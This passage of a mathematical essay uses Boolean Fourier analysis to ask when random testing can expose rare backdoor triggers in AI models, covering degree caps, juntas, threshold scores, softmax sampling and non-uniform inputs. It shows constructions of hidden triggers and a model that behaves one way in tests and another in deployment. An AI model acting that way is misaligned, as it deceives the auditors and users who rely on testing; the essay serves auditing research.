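1. Every coefficient has absolute value at most E[|g|], since a parity is always ±1.
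2. By Parseval's identity, E[g²] is the sum of s squared coefficients, so E[g²] ≤ s · E[|g|]².
3. Since g is zero outside a set of density δ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E[|g|]² ≤ δ · E[g²].
4. Together these give E[g²] ≤ sδ · E[g²], and dividing by E[g²] leaves sδ ≥ 1.

If a model and its intended function each have at most s terms, their difference has at most 2s terms, so they either agree everywhere or disagree on at least a fraction 1/(2s) of inputs. With 1,000 terms each, they disagree on at least one input in 2,000 if they differ at all, and about 13,800 random tests will detect a difference with 99.9% confidence. As with degree, the guarantee requires both functions to meet the restriction.

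The AND of k bits, with values 0 and 1, meets the uncertainty principle with equality, since it has 2^k terms and density 2^−k. The same is true of the function that marks any set defined by k independent parity conditions. For example, the function that marks the inputs on which the first 500 bits and the next 500 bits both have parity +1 has density 1/4 and only four terms, one of which multiplies 1,000 bits. A cap on terms therefore limits how rare a function can be but still allows high degree. In particular, it allows every parity, because a parity is a single term even on 1,000 bits. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so a tester would soon tell them apart.

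A related restriction requires every nonzero coefficient to be at least τ in absolute value, which makes a function Fourier-heavy. By Parseval's identity, a ±1-valued function of this kind has at most 1/τ² terms, so two different functions of this kind differ on at least τ²/2 of inputs. Conversely, a ±1-valued function with few terms must be Fourier-heavy. O'Donnell gives a result of Gopalan and colleagues that if such a function has s > 1 terms, its coefficients are multiples of 2^(1−⌊log₂ s⌋), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Its nonzero coefficients are therefore at least 2/s in absolute value.

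### Why concentrated weight fails

A function concentrated up to degree d can still have a much higher degree. Bun (2022), in the lecture notes *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, proves that f has at most ε of its weight above degree d exactly when some polynomial of degree at most d approximates it with a mean squared error of at most ε. A rare trigger has little effect on mean squared error. Bun's example is the AND of n bits, which has degree n but is almost indistinguishable from a constant. For the 20-bit AND with values ±1, the constant term carries all but about 0.000004 of the weight.

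Now take any ±1-valued f and flip its output on any set of density α. The result, f*, differs from f by 2 on that set, so the mean squared difference is 4α. The square root of the weight above degree d behaves like a length, so the triangle inequality applies:

√(tail of f*) ≤ √(tail of f) + 2√α

where the tail is the weight above degree d. Suppose f has a tail of 0.01 and α is 2^−20. Then √0.01 is 0.1 and 2√α is about 0.00195, so the tail of f* is at most 0.10195², or about 0.0104. The trigger can be any set of that density, and the model can have been anything beforehand. A developer who accepted tails of up to 0.0104 would have to accept every such modification of every model with a tail of 0.01.

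If f has no tail, then f* has a tail of at most 4α. A class that allows a tail of ε therefore contains every function that differs from a low-degree function on at most ε/4 of inputs. At ε = 0.01, this allows arbitrary behavior on one input in 400, which is common enough for ordinary testing to find. The class also allows rarer exceptions, down to a single input.

Concentration does rule out some intermediate densities. Suppose f and f* both have tails of at most ε and disagree on a fraction α of inputs. Half their difference has total weight α, and at most ε of this lies above degree d. The level-d inequality, in Filmus's version, limits the rest to 3^d · α^(3/2). So

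α ≤ 3^d · α^(3/2) + ε

If α is below 9^−d/4, the first term on the right is less than α/2, so α is below 2ε. The two functions therefore disagree on either at least 9^−d/4 of inputs or fewer than 2ε of them. With d = 3 and ε = one in a billion, any disagreement covers either at least one input in 2,916 or fewer than two in a billion. About 20,000 random tests with no disagreement would rule out the larger kind with 99.9% confidence. Without the concentration assumption, it would take about 3.5 billion such tests to show with the same confidence that the functions disagree on fewer than two inputs in a billion.

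This would be a useful guarantee if anyone could show that the tail is this small. Random testing cannot show it, because until a test happens to hit the trigger, f and f* give identical answers and therefore identical estimates of the tail. The evidence would have to come from how the model is built.

### Theorems that place a function near a junta

Several well-known theorems conclude that a function is close to a junta, which can seem to recover the stronger guarantee. By Ehud Friedgut's theorem, as O'Donnell states it, a function f with total influence at most K agrees on all but a fraction ε of inputs with some junta that depends on at most 2^(O(K/ε)) bits, where O(·) hides a constant factor.

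Guy Kindler and Shmuel Safra start from concentration instead. Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2024), in *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube*, summarize their result as follows. If a yes/no function has Fourier weight ε above degree d, it agrees with a 2^(O(d))-junta on all but an O(ε) fraction of inputs. The junta can be chosen to have degree at most d. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) notes that the junta's size depends only on d, whereas in an earlier theorem by Jean Bourgain the junta grows as the permitted error shrinks.

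A rare trigger can fall entirely within the permitted error. For the 20-bit AND, the nearby junta is the constant −1, which differs from the AND on exactly one input, the trigger. More generally, if we flip any low-degree junta's output on a tiny set of inputs, Kindler and Safra's theorem applies to the resulting function, and the original junta can serve as the nearby junta that the theorem guarantees. A tester could read that junta's entire truth table without learning anything about the flipped inputs.

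### Shallow circuits

The best-known concentration result is about circuits of AND and OR gates in a small number of layers, where each gate can take any number of inputs. Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan proved that such circuits have little high-degree weight, and used this to learn them from random examples. In O'Donnell's version, a circuit with s gates in D layers is ε-concentrated up to degree

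O(log(s/ε))^(D−1) · log(1/ε)

which grows slowly with the number of gates. If neural networks resemble shallow circuits, as Mixon and Peterson suggest, one might hope that the theorem limits hidden behavior in them.

The theorem doesn't rule out rare triggers, even in the circuits it covers. A single AND gate on all n bits is a shallow circuit, and it outputs 1 on only one of the 2^n inputs. Adding a 20-bit AND to an existing circuit takes only a gate or two, and the theorem holds almost unchanged for the new circuit.

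O'Donnell's proof shows where the trigger goes:

1. Delete every bottom-layer gate that reads at least log₂(s/ε) bits. A random input rarely satisfies an AND that wide (or fails to satisfy an OR that wide), so all the deletions together change the output on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
2. Fix most of the input bits at random. By Johan Håstad's switching lemma, each OR of narrow ANDs then very probably shrinks to a shallow decision tree. We can rewrite the tree as an AND of narrow ORs and merge it with the layer above.
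3. Repeat until the whole circuit is a shallow decision tree, which has low degree.
4. A term with very many bits would probably have kept many of them through the random fixing, and would have shown up as high-degree weight at the end. The circuit therefore had little weight on such terms to begin with.

The first step removes the gates most likely to implement a rare trigger. With 1,000 gates and ε = 0.01, the cutoff is 16.6 bits, so it removes a 20-bit AND before the main argument begins.

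The explicit constants are also discouraging. *On (not) computing the Mobius function using bounded depth circuits* (2011) quotes the original theorem as a bound of 2M · 2^(−t^(1/D)/20) on the weight above degree t, for a circuit of size M. For a two-layer circuit with 1,000 gates, this bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until t reaches about 48,000. Later work has improved the dependence on size and error. Bun cites Avishay Tal's version, in which the degree is O(log^(D−1)(s) · log(1/ε)), and *Criticality of AC^0 formulae* (2022) proves a similar bound for formulas, which are circuits that use each gate's output only once. In all of these results, the bound on the tail shrinks exponentially as the degree rises but never reaches zero, so it still allows a small enough trigger.

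The table compares the four restrictions for ±1-valued functions on n bits, where n is at least 1,000 and d and k are below 1,000.

| Restriction | Two different members disagree on at least | Allows a 20-bit AND? | Allows a 1,000-bit parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree at most d | 2^−d of inputs | Only if d ≥ 20 | No |
| Depends on at most k bits | 2^−k of inputs | Only if k ≥ 20 | No |
| At most s terms | 1/(2s) of inputs | Only if s ≥ 1,048,576 | Yes |
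| Weight above degree d at most ε | A single input, if ε ≥ 4/2^n | Yes, if ε ≥ 0.000004 | No, if ε < 1 |

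## Low-degree scores can still produce rare decisions

A model usually decides in two steps. It computes one or more real-valued scores, then either acts if a score exceeds a cutoff, as a spam filter does, or picks the option with the largest score, as an image classifier does. *Bounding the Sensitivity of Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Harsha, Klivans and Meka, 2014) defines a polynomial threshold function of degree d as the sign of a polynomial of degree d. The degree-1 case is also called a halfspace, because a linear cutoff splits the set of inputs in two. Picking the larger of two scores is also a threshold decision, since it is the same as checking whether their difference is above zero.

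The second step can greatly raise the degree, so capping the score's degree does not limit how rare a decision can be.

### Rare decisions from degree-1 scores

The sum of k bits, each +1 or −1, equals k when all of them are +1 and is at most k − 2 otherwise. Checking whether the sum exceeds k − 1 therefore computes the AND of the k bits. With k = 20, the sum exceeds this threshold on one input in 1,048,576. The decision has degree 20, although the score has degree 1. Changing the signs of some bits in the sum moves the trigger to any other pattern, so a halfspace on 1,000 bits can single out any one of the 2^1,000 possible prompts.

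A halfspace can also hide an exception inside ordinary behavior. Take the sign of

19x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … + x₂₁

The last 20 bits outweigh the first term only when they all equal −x₁, which happens on one input in 1,048,576. On every other input, the model outputs x₁.

The argument for random testing subtracted the intended function from the model and relied on the difference of two low-degree functions having low degree. Suppose the intended function is x₁, computed with the score 19x₁. The model's score differs from this one by x₂ + … + x₂₁, which has degree 1 and is nonzero on about 82% of inputs. But the model's decision differs from the intended one on fewer than one input in a million, so by the lemma the difference between the decisions has degree at least 20.

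Rare decisions can also arise when nobody has designed a conjunction. Suppose an alarm averages 100 weak clues, each a bit equal to +1 or −1, and goes off when the average is at least 0.9. It goes off only if at most five clues are −1, which happens on 79,375,496 of the 2^100 inputs, a fraction of about 6×10^−23. At a billion random tests a day, the first alarm would take about 44 billion years on average. The score has degree 1, but by the lemma the decision has degree at least 74. Logistic regression and other additive models that pass a sum through a link function have the same structure.

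Two different halfspaces need not disagree at any minimum rate, but halfspaces are still a fairly restricted class. Their VC dimension on n bits is n + 1, so the run-time defense in Christiano and colleagues' backdoor game can detect a randomly chosen trigger if its density is well below 1/n.

### Halfspaces have little high-degree weight

Halfspaces are also Fourier-concentrated, though this still leaves room for rare triggers. They are concentrated because noise rarely changes their output. The noise sensitivity of a yes/no function at rate δ is the probability that its output changes when each bit of a random input flips independently with probability δ. Yuval Peres proved in 2004 that for every halfspace, whatever its weights and cutoff, this is at most a constant times √δ. For δ = 1/m, where m is a whole number, his argument runs as follows:

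1. A halfspace on m bits responds to each bit in only one direction, so the influence of a bit equals the absolute value of its degree-1 coefficient. The squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total influence is at most √m.
2. Now take a halfspace on n bits and a random input. Put each bit into one of m blocks at random, choose one block at random, and flip all the bits in it. Each bit flips independently with probability 1/m, exactly as in the definition of noise sensitivity.
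3. If we only ever flip whole blocks, each block behaves like a single bit, and the score is linear in these m new bits. By step 1, flipping a random block changes the output with probability at most √m/m, which is √δ.

Noise affects high-degree terms the most, so a function with low noise sensitivity has little high-degree weight. A term with j bits contributes ½(1 − (1 − 2δ)^j) times its weight to the noise sensitivity. With δ = 1/m, every term of degree m or more contributes at least 43% of its weight, so a halfspace has at most 2.32/√m of its weight at those degrees. This bound falls slowly, reaching 1% only when m is about 54,000.

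Noise can change the output of a 20-bit AND only if the input satisfies the AND before or after the noise is applied. The probability of this is at most two in 1,048,576 at any noise rate. Rarer triggers therefore stay within a limit on noise sensitivity more easily.

*Fourier entropy of threshold functions and their compositions* (Shmalo, 2026) adds a second kind of concentration. If we treat the Fourier weights of a halfspace as probabilities, their entropy in bits is at most 8.937 times the total influence I, so all but a fraction ε of the weight lies on at most 2^(8.937·I/ε) terms. This bound has the same weakness, because the terms that create a rare trigger fit within the remaining fraction ε.

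### Higher degrees and the Gotsman–Linial question

For scores of higher degree, Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial conjectured in 1994 which degree-d threshold function has the largest total influence. As *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states the conjecture, the maximum is attained by a function of the sum x₁ + … + xₙ whose score alternates in sign on the d + 1 possible sums closest to zero. That function's total influence is of order d√n.

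The exact Gotsman-Linial conjecture is false, but the bound it suggested is true. Harsha and colleagues, and independently a second group, obtained the first nontrivial bounds, which grow like n^(1−1/(4d+6)) for fixed d. Kane (2012) improved this to √n times a power of log n in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*. Brynmor Chapman disproved the exact form in 2018. The weaker form stayed open until October 2026, when OpenAI released a proof. Chang, Slote and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimates for the Boolean surface area of polynomial threshold functions* that the total influence is at most 8d√n. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the proof among many results by an unreleased OpenAI model.

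Peres's block argument carries over to higher degrees, since a degree-d score is still a polynomial of degree at most d in the m block bits. Chang and colleagues therefore bound the noise sensitivity by 8d√δ. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) had already shown that a bound of order d√n on total influence is equivalent to a bound of order d√δ on noise sensitivity. By the same calculation as for halfspaces, a degree-d threshold function has at most 18.6d/√m of its Fourier weight at degree m or more.

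The main use of these bounds is in learning. Harsha and colleagues explain that low noise sensitivity lets an algorithm learn these functions from random examples to within any chosen error, but the learned copy can miss a trigger that is rarer than that error.

### What the scores give away

The position improves if the auditor can read the score as well as the decision. Let p be a score of degree at most d on n bits, and let N = 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d) be the number of terms it could have. Every parity is ±1 at every input, so |p(x)| is never more than the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. By Cauchy–Schwarz, that sum is at most √N times the square root of the sum of their squares, which by Parseval's identity is the score's root-mean-square size. Therefore

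max |p| ≤ √N · √E[p²]

For n = 100 and d = 1, N is 101 and √N is about 10.05, so a linear score on 100 bits that reaches 1 on even one input must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.0995. The average of 100 bits comes close to this limit, with a maximum of 1 and a root-mean-square size of 0.1.

That size cannot come from a handful of inputs either. By the hypercontractive bound from earlier, a polynomial of degree at most d is at least half its root-mean-square size on at least (9/16)·9^−d of inputs. At degree 1 this is one input in 16. So if a linear score on 100 bits reaches 1 anywhere, its absolute value is at least 0.0497 on at least one input in 16. (For the average of 100 bits, the true figure is 62%.)

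| Bits | Degree at most | Possible terms | Maximum ÷ root-mean-square size, at most | At least half the root-mean-square size on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 10 | 1 input in 16 |
| 100 | 2 | 5,051 | 71 | 1 in 144 |
| 100 | 3 | 166,751 | 408 | 1 in 1,296 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 32 | 1 in 16 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 166,667,501 | 12,910 | 1 in 1,296 |

An auditor can use the inequality to rule out a decision: no input can trigger it if the score's root-mean-square size is below the cutoff divided by √N. Random sampling measures this size reliably because a low-degree polynomial's mean square doesn't come mostly from a few rare inputs. At degree 1, the mean square over 10,000 random inputs has a standard error of at most 3% of its true value. For the alarm with a cutoff of 0.9, the size would have to be below 0.0896. It is actually 0.1, so the auditor cannot rule out the alarm, which can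 in fact go off. If the cutoff were 1.1, the same measurements would show that the alarm never goes off.

Random tests can also find signs of the 20-bit AND. Its score rises gradually to 20 as more bits match the trigger, so some inputs come close. The score is 14 or more on one input in 776, so 10,000 random tests would find about 13 of these near misses, although they would almost certainly not include the trigger itself.

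If the auditor also has the intended score, comparing it with the model's score is much more powerful than comparing decisions. Suppose both scores are linear on 100 bits and differ by at least 1 on some input. Then they differ by at least 0.0497 on a random input with probability at least 1/16, and 108 random tests will find such a gap with 99.9% confidence.

One test is often enough to tell two scores apart if it shows their exact values. *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem* (Grebennikov, 2026) quotes a theorem of Paul Erdős which implies that two linear scores that differ in 100 coefficients agree on at most 8% of inputs. The paper extends this to higher degrees, using an argument that GPT-6 Pro discovered. If a degree-d polynomial has r terms of degree d that share no bits, it is zero on at most a fraction C·2^d·√d/√r of inputs, where C is a fixed constant. The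 lemma's minimum of 2^−d is therefore a worst case, and two scores differ on almost all inputs if their difference has enough top-degree terms that share no bits.

Comparing scores has a practical drawback because different scores can produce the same correct decisions. For example, x₁ and x₁ + ½x₂ always have the same sign but differ on every input. An auditor who treated every gap as a fault would reject many harmless models, and one who ignored small gaps would need another reason to think those gaps never add up to a wrong decision.

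### Softmax and sampled text

A language model computes a score for each possible next token. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities, and the program running the model then usually draws a token at random. For a bit x = ±1,

e^(wx) = cosh w + x sinh w

so the exponential of a linear score is a product of one such factor per bit. Multiplying it out produces the parity of every set of bits that have nonzero weights, including the one that contains them all. If we divide each factor by its largest value, e^w, and let w grow, it approaches (1 + x)/2, the factor in the product form of AND. Exponentiating a steep linear score therefore produces very nearly an AND.

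Suppose a model chooses between a safe token and a bad one, and the bad token's score exceeds the safe one's by 10(x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 19), where each bit xᵢ is +1 or −1. When all 20 bits are +1, the difference is 10 and the model picks the bad token with probability 99.995%. If one bit is −1, the probability drops to 0.0045%. On a typical prompt, where the bits sum to about zero, it is around 3×10^−83. A tester who sees only sampled tokens is therefore unlikely to see the bad token until a prompt contains the trigger, just as with a hard cutoff.

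Log-probabilities solve this problem because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores. If the scores have degree at most d, so does this difference, and the inequalities above apply to it. The auditor needs the logarithms rather than the probabilities, since 32-bit floating-point arithmetic would round 3×10^−83 to zero.

Sampled outputs are enough for testing if the probability of a bad output is itself a low-degree polynomial q. If q equals 1 on some input, the average of q² is at least 1/N, where N is the number of multilinear monomials up to q's degree. The average of q is at least as large, because q lies between 0 and 1. A tester who draws one output for each random prompt will therefore see at least one bad output per N prompts on average. For degree 2 on 100 bits, N is 5,051, so about 35,000 samples give 99.9% confidence of seeing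 a bad output. This guarantee does not generally extend to a softmax of low-degree scores, because the resulting probabilities are not generally low-degree polynomials.

Longer text is harder to restrict because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next one. Any yes/no function of the prompt is an OR of ANDs, and both gates are halfspaces. A model with steep linear scores could therefore write the result of one AND in each token and the OR of those results in a final token. Given enough tokens, it could compute almost any function of the prompt with near certainty, even though every score had degree 1. An auditor could check the scores at each step, treating the earlier tokens as input, but those tokens are not independent fair bits. A judgment about the whole text, such as whether a program contains a bug, may not correspond to any single score.

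Ordinary tests of behavior can therefore rule out rare triggers only if the final behavior has low degree, whether that behavior is a yes/no decision after the cutoff or the probability of a bad output. A low-degree score is enough only if the auditor inspects its exact values and knows either the cutoff or what the score should have been.

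## When inputs are not uniform random bits

So far, "rare" has meant rare among strings of independent fair bits. Real prompts are distributed very differently, so a trigger that fires on half of all bit strings may never fire in a realistic test.

### A trigger that tests never contain

Suppose one input bit b is +1 in deployment and −1 in every test, perhaps because deployed prompts carry a marker that test prompts lack. A model that should always answer +1, but does so only in tests and answers −1 in deployment, computes the function −b. This function has degree 1 and is wrong on half of all bit strings, but testing will never reveal a wrong answer.

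More generally, a model that follows a function f in tests and a function g in deployment computes

½(1 − b)f + ½(1 + b)g

whose degree is at most one more than the larger of the degrees of f and g. A degree cap therefore does little to prevent deceptive alignment if a single bit reveals deployment. Hilton's example of a model that changes its behavior in 2032 is close to this case, because a handful of bits encode the year.

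This is consistent with the 2^−d lemma, which assumes that test inputs are fair random bits. Under that assumption, b is +1 in half the tests, and ten tests would almost certainly expose the model. The degree cap guarantees only that tests with randomized inputs would find the trigger. Any clue about deployment must reach the model through its input, so a tester who controls the entire input, including system instructions and web search results, can in principle reproduce that clue.

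### Testing with random strings

Nearly all random strings are gibberish. If 2^200 of the 2^1,000 possible 1,000-bit prompts make sense, a random string makes sense with probability 2^−800, so testers will not draw one. Correct answers on gibberish are still evidence about sensible prompts if the model and the intended function both have low degree. If both have degree 3, correct answers on 52 random strings are strong evidence that the model is right on every string, including the sensible ones.

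The difficulty is deciding what the model should do with gibberish. A tester can check a prohibition such as "never reveal this password" on any string, but "answer the user's question correctly" has no clear meaning when there is no question. If the tester accepts any answer to gibberish, there is no longer a single intended function to subtract from the model, and the argument fails.

Testing on random strings can also raise false alarms. In plain ASCII text, the first bit of every byte is 0. A model that misbehaves only when the first bit of the prompt is 1 fails on half of all random strings but on no ASCII text.

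A tester can keep prompts readable by randomizing whole passages instead of single bits. The tester writes a template with m switches, each of which chooses between two passages of equal length at a fixed place, such as a deployment marker and a test marker, "2025" and "2032", or two customers' names. Each input bit then either stays fixed or depends on one switch, so it is a polynomial of degree at most 1 in the switches. Substituting these polynomials into a degree-d polynomial in the input bits gives a polynomial of degree at most d in the m switches, much as in Peres's argument with blocks of bits.

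The 2^−d lemma therefore applies to the template's 2^m prompts. With 30 switches and degree 3, a tester can check about a billion readable prompts with 99.9% confidence by testing 52 of them at random. The guarantee covers only prompts the template can produce, so this method is most useful when the tester already suspects a particular clue.

### Degree depends on the encoding

Language models read text as tokens, and each token in a vocabulary of 65,536 can be encoded in 16 bits. A trigger that fires when the fifth token is one particular token is an AND of 16 bits, so it has degree 16 in the bits. If we treat whole tokens as the variables, the same trigger depends on one variable and has degree 1. In general, a product of d bits involves at most d tokens, so the degree in tokens is never higher than the degree in bits. A function of d tokens is a polynomial of degree at most 16d in the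 bits, so the degree in tokens can be up to 16 times lower.

A function's degree can change even between two bit encodings of the same input. For example, replacing the first bit x₁ with y₁ = x₁x₂…xₙ and leaving the other bits alone gives a one-to-one encoding that keeps random strings uniformly random. In this encoding, the parity of all n original bits has degree 1, while the original first bit, which equals y₁x₂…xₙ, has degree n.

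A one-to-one re-encoding of n-bit strings as n-bit strings cannot give a rare trigger a low degree. It preserves the trigger's density δ, so the trigger's degree is still at least log₂(1/δ). A rare trigger can have a low degree only if the encoding has variables with rare values, as tokens do.

Features that a network learns can also make a rare trigger low-degree. For example, a network might compute an internal variable that records whether the prompt mentions a particular person, and later layers could use it as a single input. If one such variable records whether the trigger is present, the trigger has degree 1 in the features, even if detecting it takes hundreds of input bits. A cap on degree in learned features therefore gives little assurance against rare-trigger behavior unless the developer also knows how rare the features' values can be.

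### The Efron–Stein decomposition

To measure degree in tokens, we need a version of the Fourier expansion for variables with more than two values. The Efron–Stein decomposition, also called the Hoeffding decomposition or functional ANOVA, provides one for any independent variables. As O'Donnell proves, every function f has exactly one decomposition

f = Σ f_S

where S runs over all sets of variables, f_S depends only on the variables in S, and the product of f_S with any function of a smaller subset of S averages to zero. The first few pieces are

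f_∅ = E[f]

f_{i} = E[f | xᵢ] − E[f]

f_{i,j} = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − E[f | xᵢ] − E[f | xⱼ] + E[f]

where E[f | xᵢ] is the average of f with xᵢ held fixed. Larger sets continue the same pattern of alternating signs. For fair bits, f_S is simply the Fourier term f̂(S)x^S. The weight of a piece is its mean square, and the weights add up to E[f²], as in Parseval's identity.

The degree of f is the size of the largest S for which f_S is not zero. Equivalently, it is the smallest d for which f is a sum of functions that each depend on at most d variables. This second definition does not involve probabilities, so degree depends on how we divide the input into variables but not on how those variables are distributed, while the weights depend on both.

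In one of O'Donnell's examples, two letters are drawn uniformly from a, b and c, and f equals 1 when both are c and 0 otherwise. The mean is 1/9. The piece for each letter is 2/9 if that letter is c and −1/9 otherwise. The piece for the pair is 4/9 if both letters are c, −2/9 if one is, and 1/9 if neither is. The weight of each piece is the average of its square, so 1/9 of the total weight is at degree 0, 4/9 at degree 1 and 4/9 at degree 2.

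The same calculation works for tokens. If each trigger token has probability λ, the shares for a two-token trigger at degrees 0, 1 and 2 are λ², 2λ(1 − λ) and (1 − λ)². With λ = 1/65,536, about 99.997% of the weight is at degree 2. A one-token trigger has shares of λ at degree 0 and 1 − λ at degree 1, which puts 99.998% of its weight at degree 1 for the same λ. If the token is encoded as bits, the weight of the same one-token trigger is centered on degree 8.

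For fair bits, the level-d inequality showed that small sets have little low-degree weight. A one-token trigger shows that this is no longer true for tokens. The inequality relied on low-degree polynomials not being very spiky, and O'Donnell's general version of that limit is much weaker when λ is small:

E[h⁴] ≤ (9/λ)^d · (E[h²])²

for any h of degree at most d. Repeating the earlier argument with this limit bounds a trigger's weight at degree d or less by (3/√λ)^d · α^(3/2), where α is its density. For the one-token trigger, α = λ, and the bound at degree 1 is 3λ, three times the trigger's total weight.

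### The lemma with λ^d

The exact lemma still holds, with 2^−d replaced by λ^d. Suppose the variables are independent, each has at least two possible values, and every value has probability at least λ. If f has degree at most d and is not zero everywhere, then f is nonzero with probability at least λ^d.

The proof is the same induction as for fair bits, and only the case where f depends on the last variable changes:

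1. There are two values a and b of the last variable for which the difference r(x′) = f(x′, a) − f(x′, b) is not zero everywhere, where x′ is the other n − 1 variables.
2. Write f as a sum of functions of at most d variables each. Those that don't involve the last variable cancel in r, and the rest lose one variable, so r has degree at most d − 1.
3. By the induction assumption, r is nonzero with probability at least λ^(d−1).
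4. Wherever r is nonzero, f(x′, a) and f(x′, b) cannot both be zero. The last variable therefore makes f nonzero with probability at least λ, which gives λ^d in total.

The bound is exact for a trigger that requires d variables to take particular values of probability λ. For uniformly random tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536, it gives:

| Degree in tokens at most | Smallest possible disagreement | Random tests for 99.9% confidence | Time at a billion tests a day |
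|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 65,536 | about 453,000 | 39 seconds |
| 2 | 1 in 4.3 billion | about 30 billion | 30 days |
| 3 | 1 in 281 trillion | about 1.9 quadrillion | 5,300 years |

The tester should draw the tokens uniformly, whatever their frequencies in real text, because this makes λ as large as possible. If the tester used natural frequencies and the rarest token had probability one in a billion, even a degree-1 model would take about 6.9 billion tests.

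We need most of the tests because we don't know which tokens matter. A template that offers two equally likely tokens at each position has λ = 1/2, so 52 tests are enough at degree 3.

### Strongly biased bits

Some bits are almost always 0, such as a bit that records whether a prompt contains a certain rare word. If each bit is independently 1 with probability p, and p is at most 1/2, the lemma's lower bound on disagreement is p^d. With p = 0.01 and degree 3, the smallest possible disagreement is one input in a million.

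For fair bits, Kindler and Safra showed that a yes/no function with little weight above degree d is close to a junta. Dinur and colleagues show that this fails when each bit is 1 with a small probability p. At degree 1, their example is an OR of up to about √ε/p bits, where ε is roughly the weight above degree 1. For example, an alarm that goes off if a prompt contains any of 10,000 words, each with probability one in a million, goes off on about 1% of prompts. Adding up the 10,000 bits is a degree-1 calculation, and it gives the same answer as the alarm unless two or more of the words appear, which happens on about one prompt in 20,000. But any function that agrees with the alarm on 99.9% of prompts has to read about 9,000 of the bits.

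Dinur and colleagues prove that such functions are close to what they call sparse juntas. These are low-degree polynomials in 0/1 bits that may have a huge number of terms, but only a bounded number of them are nonzero on an average input. To reduce biased bits to fair ones, they keep each bit with probability 2p, set the others to 0, and flip a fair coin for each bit kept, so every bit is 1 with probability p. They then apply Kindler and Safra's theorem to each random set of kept bits and use a separate theorem to combine the resulting juntas into one polynomial.

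Friedgut's theorem, that functions of low total influence are close to juntas, can also fail when the bits are heavily biased. O'Donnell's example is an OR of n bits, each 1 with probability about 0.69/n. It is true half the time and has a total influence of only about 1.4, yet no junta that reads a vanishing fraction of the bits agrees with it on 90% of inputs.

These failures matter little to an auditor, because even with fair bits, being close to a junta does not rule out rare triggers. Yes/no functions of exactly low degree are still juntas however biased the bits are, because degree does not depend on the distribution.

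### Inputs with a fixed number of ones

In one-hot encoding, each token becomes 65,536 bits, exactly one of which is 1. A 1,000-token prompt therefore contains exactly 1,000 ones, so the bits are not independent. The lemma for tokens covers this case directly. Amireddy and colleagues study a looser constraint, in which only the total number of ones is fixed. The set of n-bit strings with exactly k ones is called a slice.

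Two different polynomials can agree on every string in a slice, the set of strings with exactly k ones. For example, the sum of the bits minus k is zero throughout the slice and nonzero everywhere else, so it matches the zero polynomial only on the slice. A model can therefore match its intended function on the whole slice and differ from it on every other input, and tests restricted to the slice would not detect the difference.

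If a polynomial of degree d is nonzero somewhere on the slice, Amireddy and colleagues prove that it is nonzero on at least a fraction

(t/n)^d · (1 − 1/t^c)

of the slice, where t is the smaller of k and n − k, c is a small positive constant, and d is at most t^c. When half the bits are ones, this is nearly 2^−d, compared with an earlier bound of 4^−d. The small correction is necessary. The function that checks whether two particular bits are equal has degree 1 in arithmetic modulo 2, but on strings of 100 bits with 50 ones it is true only 49/99 of the time, slightly less than half.

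The proof for strings with half ones also reduces the problem to fair bits. It pairs up the positions at random and makes the two bits in each pair opposites, so n/2 coin flips determine a string with exactly n/2 ones. As a function of these flips, the polynomial still has degree at most d, so the 2^−d lemma applies unless the polynomial is zero on all of these strings. Most of the proof is spent showing that this rarely happens.

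*A Dense Model Theorem for the Boolean Slice* (Kalai, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2024) describes the slice of n-bit strings with exactly half ones as almost interchangeable with the full set of n-bit strings for functions of degree well below √n. High-degree functions can behave differently on the two sets. For example, the parity of all n bits is constant on the slice but evenly split on uniformly random strings.

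### Dependent inputs

The last step of the λ^d proof works without independence, as long as the last variable takes each of its values with probability at least λ whatever values the other variables take. If every variable has this property, the remaining variables keep it when we leave one out, so the induction still works.

*Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights* (2017) calls a distribution on bits δ-unbiased if each bit has probability at least δ of being +1 and at least δ of being −1, whatever the values of the other bits. It proves that, under such a distribution, if a polynomial has a term with k bits and no larger term contains all of those bits, then with probability at least δ^k the polynomial's absolute value is at least that of the term's coefficient. This lower bound also helps with the problem of errors too small to notice, provided the coefficient is large enough.

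The Ising model is a standard example of dependent bits. Each pair of bits has a coupling that makes them tend to agree or disagree, and each bit has its own bias. If w is the largest total, for any one bit, of the absolute values of its couplings and its bias, then δ is at least ½e^(−2w). For w = 1 this is about 0.068, and a degree-3 disagreement covers at least one input in about 3,200. For w = 2 it is about 0.009, and the bound falls to one in 1.3 million.

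The Ising model is one kind of Markov random field, a distribution in which a graph connects some pairs of variables and each variable is independent of the rest given its neighbors. Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025) show in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* that any setting of k bits has probability at least δ^k under a δ-unbiased distribution, so each output of a k-junta occurs with at least that probability.

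Correlated inputs also make it harder for a tester to find out which bits a junta reads. With independent bits, a bit that the model ignores has no correlation with the output. But if x₂ usually copies x₁ and the model reads only x₁, then x₂ correlates with the output too. Chandrasekaran and Klivans hold a bit's neighbors fixed and measure the correlation that remains, which is zero for every ignored bit. With high probability, their algorithm recovers the junta exactly, including any rare exceptions. It is efficient when the junta's size and the number of neighbors are both at most of order log n, and it requires a small random perturbation of each bit's own bias.

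Researchers have also extended results on Fourier-concentrated functions to correlated inputs. *Influences in Mixing Measures* (Koehler, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2023) proves versions of two classic theorems on influence for Markov random fields in which correlations fade with distance. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues, 2026) shows that low-degree learning works under nearly every Ising model known to mix rapidly, for every class of functions that Fourier methods can learn from independent bits, including shallow circuits and halfspaces.

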